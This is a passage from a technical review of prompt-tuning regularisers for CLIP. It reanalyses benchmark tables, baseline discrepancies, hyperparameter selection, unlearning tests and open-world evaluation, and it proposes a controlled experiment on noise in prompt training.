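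A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. On pathMNIST, a medical image dataset, DOR cut CoOp's calibration error on novel classes from 61.28 to 14.99, mostly by making its predictions less confident. Accuracy rose only from 31.58 to 35.68, still below zero-shot CLIP's 44.71.

Randomness accounts for only a small part of DOR's effect. When Wang and colleagues drew new nouns every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps instead of every step, CoOp's calibration error on novel classes was 6.72, 7.00 and 7.43. On EuroSAT, where CoOp trains for at most 600 steps, the slowest schedule uses a single fixed set of nouns. Frequent redrawing contributed 0.94 points of the total 8.09-point improvement in calibration, and the rest came from anchoring names outside the base classes. Jung and Lee likewise gained little from sampling names at random in SAR.

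The choice of nouns also matters little. In a separate comparison, the error on novel classes was 7.09 with related nouns, 7.33 with randomly chosen nouns and 7.72 with the least related nouns. Removing the novel classes from the pool raised the error only from 6.49 to 6.77, so DOR does not depend on the pool happening to contain the test names. Anchoring those names directly gave an error of 4.34, but this requires knowing them in advance.

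### Changes with a meaning and random vectors

Bayesian prompt learning and ReBaPL add noise to the prompt vectors instead. A person can check what a changed word or image means and decide what the right answer should be, but a random shift in a prompt vector may not correspond to any wording, and one can control only its size. *Multiple Stochastic Prompt Tuning for Few-shot Adaptation under Extreme Domain Shift* (2025) shows that the details of such noise matter. With one training image per class, one version with random prompt vectors did at least as well as fixed vectors, while another did about five points worse.

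However, changes of case, punctuation and wording may alter how CLIP ranks images even when they preserve the meaning, which is why *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) examines them. There is also little sign that meaning is what helps in training, since shuffled words did nearly as well as synonyms in ANPrompt's ablations, and random nouns did nearly as well as related ones in DOR's. The evidence is stronger for images, because mild crops helped CoPrompt and strong distortions hurt it. But strong distortions also change the features more, so the size of the change could explain that result as well.

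None of the experiments on CoPrompt, ProMetaR, ANPrompt or DOR compares a meaningful change with a random vector of the same size. The nearest comparison comes from outside prompt tuning, in *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which trained an image encoder with random noise added either to the pixels or to the patch vectors that enter the transformer. Noise on the vectors gave 80.89 per cent accuracy on a dataset of bird species and 82.25 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 79.33 and 80.17 per cent for noise on the pixels.

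Choi and colleagues give a geometric explanation. If a matrix P turns pixels into patch vectors, pixel noise with variance σ² in every direction becomes vector noise with covariance σ²PPᵀ, which is stronger in some directions than in others. They measured a ratio of 8.4 between the strongest and weakest directions, compared with 1.15 for noise added to the vectors. This is evidence against assuming that noise is safer in the input than in the vectors. But pixel noise has no more meaning than vector noise, and the encoder's weights could adapt, so the result is little evidence of how synonyms or crops would work with a frozen CLIP.

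CoPrompt would suit a direct test. One could measure how far the random crops move the frozen image features, then train again with uncropped images and add random vectors of that length to their features. If accuracy on novel classes stayed the same, the benefit of the crops would come from adding noise to the anchor's target, and would not depend on the crops still showing the same class of object.

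## How much the benchmark results show

Most of the evidence for anchors, dropout and random prompts is an equally weighted average over the same eleven datasets. Such an average can hide which datasets produced a gain. *Bayesian Prompt Learning for Image-Language Model Generalization* (Derakhshani, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) lists accuracy on the novel classes of every dataset, so its gain can be broken down by dataset. Its conditional method adds a random offset to CoCoOp's prompt and improved on CoCoOp by 3.25 points.

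### Two datasets supply most of the gain

The figures for zero-shot CLIP and CoCoOp in this table come from the 2022 experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

| Dataset (novel classes) | Zero-shot CLIP | CoCoOp | With random offset | Gain over CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 64.05 | 60.04 | 75.30 | +15.26 |
| FGVCAircraft | 36.29 | 23.71 | 35.00 | +11.29 |
| DTD | 59.90 | 56.00 | 60.80 | +4.80 |
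| UCF101 | 77.50 | 73.45 | 75.77 | +2.32 |
| Caltech101 | 94.00 | 93.81 | 94.93 | +1.12 |
| SUN397 | 75.35 | 76.86 | 77.87 | +1.01 |
| Food101 | 91.22 | 91.29 | 92.13 | +0.84 |
| ImageNet | 68.14 | 70.43 | 70.93 | +0.50 |
| OxfordPets | 97.26 | 97.69 | 98.00 | +0.31 |
| StanfordCars | 74.89 | 73.59 | 73.23 | −0.36 |
| Flowers102 | 77.80 | 71.75 | 70.40 | −1.35 |

The mean gain over the eleven datasets was 3.25 points. EuroSAT and FGVCAircraft together contributed 26.55 of the 35.74 points gained in total, or 74 per cent. The other nine datasets gained 1.02 points on average, and the median gain over all eleven was 1.01.

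The 11.29-point gain on aircraft mostly reflects how badly CoCoOp did there. The random offset raised accuracy from CoCoOp's 23.71% to 35.00%, still below zero-shot CLIP. An ordinary ensemble of CoCoOp prompts, with no learned distribution, reached 32.63%, which accounts for 8.92 points of the gain.

The average gives EuroSAT, which has five novel classes, the same weight as ImageNet, which has 500. The Bayesian method beat zero-shot CLIP on novel classes by an average of 0.72 points over all eleven datasets, but was 0.33 points worse when EuroSAT was excluded.

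The method seems to be better than CoCoOp. It gained on nine of eleven datasets, and the chance of at least nine gains would be about 3 per cent if gains and losses were equally likely on each dataset. The size of the gain is much less certain. If we treat the datasets as a random sample of possible tasks, the average gain has a standard error of 1.6 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 6.8. EuroSAT also contributes more than its share to the gains of PromptSRC, ProMetaR and CaPT.

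### Several values for one baseline

CoOp's average accuracy on novel classes is 63.22 in some papers and 67.99 in others. The lower figure comes from Zhou and colleagues, and the higher from the tables of Yao and colleagues, though their text quotes 63.22. Later papers copied one or the other. KgCoOp's anchor gains 10.38 points over the lower figure but only 5.61 over the higher.

Both experiments used ViT-B/16, sixteen shots, three seeds and four vectors initialised from "a photo of a". Different training lengths, the obvious explanation for the gap between their results, would probably have changed base accuracy more. The ten-epoch CoOp that Zhang and colleagues trained was 6.46 points better than the 2022 version on novel classes and 1.87 points worse on base classes. At that rate, a 4.77-point rise on novel classes should come with a fall of about 1.4 points on base classes, but the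 two base accuracies differed by only 0.06 points (82.69 against 82.63).

Results on the individual datasets are mixed. On cars and aircraft, novel accuracy was over eight points higher in the later experiment and base accuracy was one to two points lower, as expected with shorter training. On flowers and human actions, novel accuracy was 9.88 and 8.42 points higher, with no loss on base classes. On EuroSAT and ImageNet, novel accuracy was slightly lower.

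Training length could still explain much of this, because base accuracy may level off while novel accuracy keeps falling. But the published averages do not establish this, and other differences in the code could matter as much. Yao and colleagues say they followed the training schedules of CoOp and ProGrad. Running both codebases for the same number of epochs would show how much training length matters.

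The KgCoOp experiments also gave two different HMs for the same loss. With an anchor weight of zero, KgCoOp's loss is the same as CoOp's, but the HM was 75.38 in the test of different weights and 74.60 for CoOp in the main table. The anchor improved HM by 1.62 over the first figure and by 2.40 over the second.

Papers copy some baselines and rerun others, which also makes their results harder to compare. The CoCoOp results in the KgCoOp tables match the 2022 results on every dataset, while the CoOp results are new. CoCoOp's lead over CoOp on novel classes therefore shrinks from 8.47 points to 3.70 solely because of the new CoOp results. Zhu and colleagues obtained 61.26 for CoOp and 60.77 for CoCoOp, in a set-up where zero-shot CLIP scored 65.91. CoCoOp thus trailed CoOp by 0.49 points, and CoOp trailed CLIP by 4.65 points, compared with 11.00 in the 2022 results.

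### How far early stopping would go

A regulariser's gain looks larger when the unregularised prompt has trained for too long. Suppose we use the ten-epoch CoOp as the baseline instead:

| Method | Base accuracy (%) | Novel accuracy (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, 2022 results | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoOp, ten epochs | 80.82 | 69.68 | 74.84 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 |
| KgCoOp | 80.73 | 73.60 | 77.00 |
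| CoCoOp with a random offset | 80.10 | 74.94 | 77.43 |

The last four rows differ by at most 0.72 points on base classes, so their novel accuracies can be compared fairly. Shorter training alone accounts for 62 per cent of KgCoOp's gain over the 2022 CoOp and 55 per cent of the Bayesian method's. KgCoOp's anchor still adds about four points beyond early stopping.

These percentages are rough, because the rows come from different implementations, and someone still has to choose the ten epochs.

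Regularised methods have the same problem. *Patch-Prompt Aligned Bayesian Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* reports the effect of training for 50 more epochs on five datasets. On Flowers102, base accuracy rose by 1.21 points, novel accuracy fell by 2.44, and the HM fell by 1.37. The paper calls the changes in HM marginal, but on this dataset the longer training reduced the method's lead over CoCoOp from 1.70 points to 0.33.

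A fairer comparison would plot novel accuracy against base accuracy for each method's prompt after every epoch. A regulariser that only slows training would trace the same curve as CoOp, while a useful one would trace a higher curve.

### Settings chosen with labels that few-shot users lack

Many few-shot results rely on extra labels, often to choose one or two settings. *CLIP-Adapter* (2021) trains a small network on CLIP's image features and mixes its output with the original features. The best mixing ratio differed between datasets, and it was the only training setting that the experiments varied across them. Tip-Adapter, which compares test images with stored training images, originally searched for its two mixing weights on the test set, according to the 2026 study of blending ratios by Li and colleagues.

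Hyperparameter tuning can also make a simple method look new. TaskRes adds learned offsets to CLIP's class vectors. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* found that this is equivalent to a linear classifier that starts from those vectors and uses a different learning-rate scale for each dataset.

Cross-validation did no better than chance on small language tasks, and *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that it also failed to identify good settings from a few images. The paper also tested nine settings of the vision model DINOv2-small with one shot per class. Accuracy ranged from 42.48 to 71.01 on EuroSAT, but only from 60.45 to 61.92 on aircraft. Combining models trained with different learning rates gave 70.21 on EuroSAT and 63.39 on aircraft, so an ensemble can remove much of the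 need to choose a single setting.

*CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) trains the matrix that maps image features into CLIP's shared space, with a penalty of weight λ. Setting λ to 1/N or 1/N², where N is the number of shots, worked as well as choosing it by grid search with validation data.

Hyperparameters in prompt tuning can be chosen using the novel classes themselves. Yao and colleagues chose the anchor weight that gave the best HM, the same measure they report as their result. Derakhshani and colleagues say they chose the number of random draws for each dataset by cross-validation. This is reasonable for base classes, but cross-validation on base-class images does not measure accuracy on novel ones. The amount of tuning also matters. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* reports seven alternative designs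 for a single prompt, none of which clearly beat retuning the anchor's weight.

Picking the best of several results produces an apparent gain even when the settings are equally good. With seven such settings and independent normal errors, the best result exceeds the true value by 1.35 standard errors on average.

### Three seeds, different encoders and extra text

Most papers average three random seeds, which leaves a lot of noise on EuroSAT. The standard deviation of DMC's HM there was 3.65, so a three-seed average has a standard error of 3.65/√3, or 2.1 points. The overall average covers 11 datasets, so EuroSAT contributes 2.1/11, or 0.19 points, to its standard error. If two methods both vary this much, EuroSAT alone gives the difference between their overall averages a standard error of √2 × 0.19, or 0.27 points. The gap between VaMP's HM of 82.37 and DroPLe's 82.10 is also 0.27 points.

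The size of a gain also depends on the image encoder. In Yao and colleagues' sixteen-shot experiments, the anchor raised CoOp's accuracy on novel classes by 5.61 points with ViT-B/16 and by 10.13 points with ResNet-50. Gains from different encoders therefore can't be compared directly.

Some methods use information that others do not. NFL used the names of the novel classes in training, and CoPrompt and ANPrompt used descriptions written by language models. In their survey, Cui and colleagues rank CoPrompt in the same table as CoOp, though they note CoPrompt's language model, adapters and image augmentations. Such information is often easy to obtain, and using it is legitimate, but the right baseline is then zero-shot CLIP with the same descriptions, or CoOp with an anchor to them.

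The problem is similar when a method changes several parts at once. *Dropout Prompt Learning* reports an HM 5.10 points higher than KgCoOp's, but includes no run that removes only the randomness from its importance-weighted dropout.

### Novel classes that CLIP already knows

The prompt is not trained on the "novel" classes, but CLIP's 400 million image-text training pairs may include many images of them. Zero-shot CLIP identifies the novel breeds in OxfordPets with 97.26 per cent accuracy, which would be hard to explain if its training data had contained none of them. The base-to-novel test therefore largely measures how well a prompt preserves what CLIP learned in pre-training.

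Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tried to remove that knowledge before testing few-shot methods. They adapted an unlearning technique that looks for weights to which the classes to be forgotten are unusually sensitive. If F_f measures a weight's importance for those classes and F_r its importance for other data, the technique leaves the weight alone unless F_f > αF_r. Otherwise it multiplies the weight by

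β = min(λF_r / F_f, 1).

With λ = 1, a weight that matters ten times as much for the forgotten classes shrinks to a tenth of its value. CLIP's average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by less than 3 points for nearly all the forgotten datasets.

They then trained each method on 1 to 16 images per class of the forgotten dataset. Averaged over seven datasets and all shots, accuracy fell from 71.4 to 15.3 for CoOp, from 74.7 to 20.1 for PromptSRC, and from 74.9 to 19.2 for LoRA. KgCoOp reached 6.8. An anchor to a model that no longer recognises the classes could easily limit how well the prompt learns them. But PromptSRC, which also has anchors, scored higher than the same kind of prompts without them (20.1 against 15.8), so anchoring does not always hurt accuracy in this test.

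The drop may overstate how much the methods depend on CLIP's knowledge, because unlearning a class can damage the model in ways that never seeing the class would not. Kravets and colleagues checked this by training small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet without dogs, birds or vehicles. They compared these with models that had been trained on every class and had then unlearned the same groups, and concluded that the two kinds of model were similar.

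The few-shot scores were indeed low in both cases, but the ranking of methods changed:

| Classes | CoOp, never seen | KgCoOp, never seen | CoOp, unlearned | KgCoOp, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 2.59 | 6.48 | 4.44 | 4.43 |
| Birds | 1.90 | 8.13 | 4.67 | 5.13 |
| Vehicles | 4.27 | 8.42 | 5.61 | 6.00 |

KgCoOp beat CoOp on all three groups when the model had never seen the classes, but the two were nearly equal after unlearning. It is therefore risky to conclude from the main results that anchors fail on unfamiliar classes. SEPRES, the method Kravets and colleagues propose, also looks better after unlearning, scoring 34.71 on unlearned birds and 17.51 on birds the model had never seen.

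These experiments train and test on the same classes, so they do not repeat the base-to-novel test with classes unknown to CLIP. Such a test would be very hard for any prompt, because the text encoder has little basis for placing the class vector of a name that CLIP has never connected with an image. A regulariser would not help, since it can only preserve knowledge CLIP already has. The benchmark supports claims about retaining CLIP's knowledge of familiar classes, but not about recognising new diseases or products.

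### When base and novel classes compete

The standard test also limits the classifier to names from the image's own half of the classes, base or novel. Suppose an image of a base class has a similarity of 0.28 with its own name, 0.26 with the closest other base name and 0.30 with a novel name (invented numbers). The classifier gets this image right when it chooses among base names only, but wrong when it chooses among all names.

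The standard test is therefore easy to do well on without a new regulariser. Using CoOp for base classes and zero-shot CLIP for novel ones would give accuracies of 82.69 and 74.22, for an HM of 78.23. That is higher than KgCoOp's 77.00 and the Bayesian method's 77.43, and only 1.74 points below PromptSRC's 79.97.

In the joint test by Zhou and colleagues, which used the base and novel class names together, zero-shot CLIP scored 6.56 points below the average of its separate base and novel accuracies, CoOp 7.41 points below, and CoCoOp 6.95 points below. The comparison is rough because the base and novel halves contain different numbers of test images, but it suggests that combining the names lowers accuracy by about the same amount for all three methods and doesn't change their ranking.

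*DeCoOp* (2024) showed that, on a dataset of car models, CoOp was worse than zero-shot CLIP both at telling images of base classes from images of novel ones and at telling the novel classes apart. The HM does not measure the first of these losses. DeCoOp therefore trains a detector to separate images of base classes from images of novel ones, and sends the novel ones to a classifier that uses zero-shot text features.

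*OpenworldAUC* (2025) combines detection and classification in one score. The score is the probability that, for one base image and one novel image drawn at random, the detector ranks the base image as more likely to be base and both images receive the right class. If these three events were independent, a method with 84 per cent base accuracy, 76 per cent novel accuracy and 91 per cent correct rankings would score 0.84 × 0.76 × 0.91, or 58 per cent. Raising correct rankings to 95 per cent would add about as much as raising novel accuracy by 3.5 points.

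*Rethinking Open-world Prompt Tuning* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2026) obtained such an improvement without training a detector. Its method, ERF, computes an image's probabilities over all class names and takes two scores from them, the highest base-class probability and the sum of the base-class probabilities. It replaces each score with its rank among all the test images, then averages the two ranks with more weight on the more confident prediction. The share of correct rankings was 95.26 per cent, compared with 90.92 per cent for the trained detector from *OpenworldAUC*. However, ERF needs the names of the novel classes. It also needs a whole set of test images for the ranking, so it does not suit images that arrive one at a time.

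In the open-world test, if a detector is good at separating base-class images from novel-class ones, the tuned prompt can specialise in the base classes while zero-shot CLIP classifies the rest. An anchor or random prompt is then useful only if it raises base-class accuracy, raises novel-class accuracy above zero-shot CLIP's, or makes detection easier.

### Prompts, adapters and weight updates

Prompt tuning is one of several ways to adapt CLIP, and even a well-regularised prompt may be a poor choice if a simpler method works better. To tune the methods' hyperparameters equally, a comparison would have to give each method the same labels, the same number of candidate settings and the same rule for choosing among them. No published comparison does all of this, but several avoid separate tuning on each dataset.

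Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, trained LoRA matrices with the same hyperparameters across eleven datasets and all numbers of shots. They report substantial improvements over prompt and adapter methods. They say prompt learning still has potential, and offer LoRA as a baseline for measuring its progress. LoRA's advantage is smaller against a stronger prompt method. Using the original CLIP, Kravets and colleagues found that LoRA led CoOp by 3.5 points but PromptSRC by only 0.2.

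Linear classifiers are also hard to beat. Li and colleagues tested blending ratios on ten datasets with five encoders. CLAP and LP++, two linear methods that need no validation data, beat the best blend by 1.92 and 1.46 points, even though the blend's weight came from the test labels. This shows that a simple classifier can beat a carefully tuned alternative, but it does not rank linear classifiers against prompts.

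The newest comparison casts doubt on a basic assumption of the field, that training all of CLIP's weights on a few images must overfit. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) trained the whole model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using 30 epochs and one learning rate across eleven datasets, three encoders and five shot counts. Full fine-tuning outperformed LoRA, LP++ and CoOp throughout.

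Full training with Adam, a more common optimiser, averaged 14.51 per cent accuracy on six datasets, compared with 74.93 per cent with SGD. Adam divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its typical size. With few images, that estimate is too small, so the steps are too large. On three datasets, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's. When Mrabah and colleagues scaled Adam's learning rate to match SGD's first step, its average accuracy rose to 76.03 per cent, slightly above SGD's.

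In any comparison between prompts and weight updates, a difference in optimiser can look like a difference in overfitting. These results weaken the case for prompts less on novel classes, because they cover only classes with training images. An ordinary linear classifier has no weights for a new class, but LoRA and full training can use new class names through the text encoder, so comparing them with prompts on the base-to-novel test would be a natural next step.

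### An experiment that would isolate randomness

None of these comparisons shows whether randomness itself reduces overfitting. Noise on a prompt changes the objective as well as making training random. If ε is standard Gaussian noise and s its width, the average loss for small s is approximately

E[L(v + sε)] ≈ L(v) + (s²/2) tr(H),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and tr(H) the sum of its diagonal entries. The extra term penalises prompts in sharply curved regions. A deterministic method could apply the same penalty, so an improvement from noisy training does not show that random draws are necessary.

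One can separate the two effects by keeping the objective and reducing the randomness:

1. Train CoOp with four vectors in three versions: without noise, with one random draw of ε per step, and with the gradient averaged over 64 draws per step. The last two have the same average objective, but the gradient noise from ε has an eighth of the standard deviation with 64 draws.
2. Repeat all three versions with KgCoOp's anchor, to find out whether noise adds anything once the prompt stays close to CLIP.
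3. Use the same images, batches, optimiser and number of steps in every version, and save the prompt after each epoch.
4. Divide the classes of each dataset into base, validation and novel groups. Choose the noise width and anchor weight on the validation group, and use the novel group only for the final test.
5. Repeat with 20 random choices of images and class groups, shared by all versions. Report each dataset separately, and compare novel accuracy at equal base accuracy.
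6. Test each noisy prompt once without noise and once with predictions averaged over ten draws. Compare the averaged predictions with an ensemble of ten prompts trained without noise.

Training six versions 20 times on each of eleven datasets takes 1,320 main runs, in addition to the tuning runs and the extra prompts for the ensemble. If the paired difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 2 points on a dataset, the standard error of the mean difference over 20 repetitions is 0.45 points.

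If one draw and 64 draws both beat training without noise by the same amount, the smoother objective explains the gain. If one draw does better than 64 at equal base accuracy, the randomness of the updates itself helps. If the noisy prompts do better only when their predictions are averaged, but no better than the ordinary ensemble, the benefit comes from combining several classifiers.
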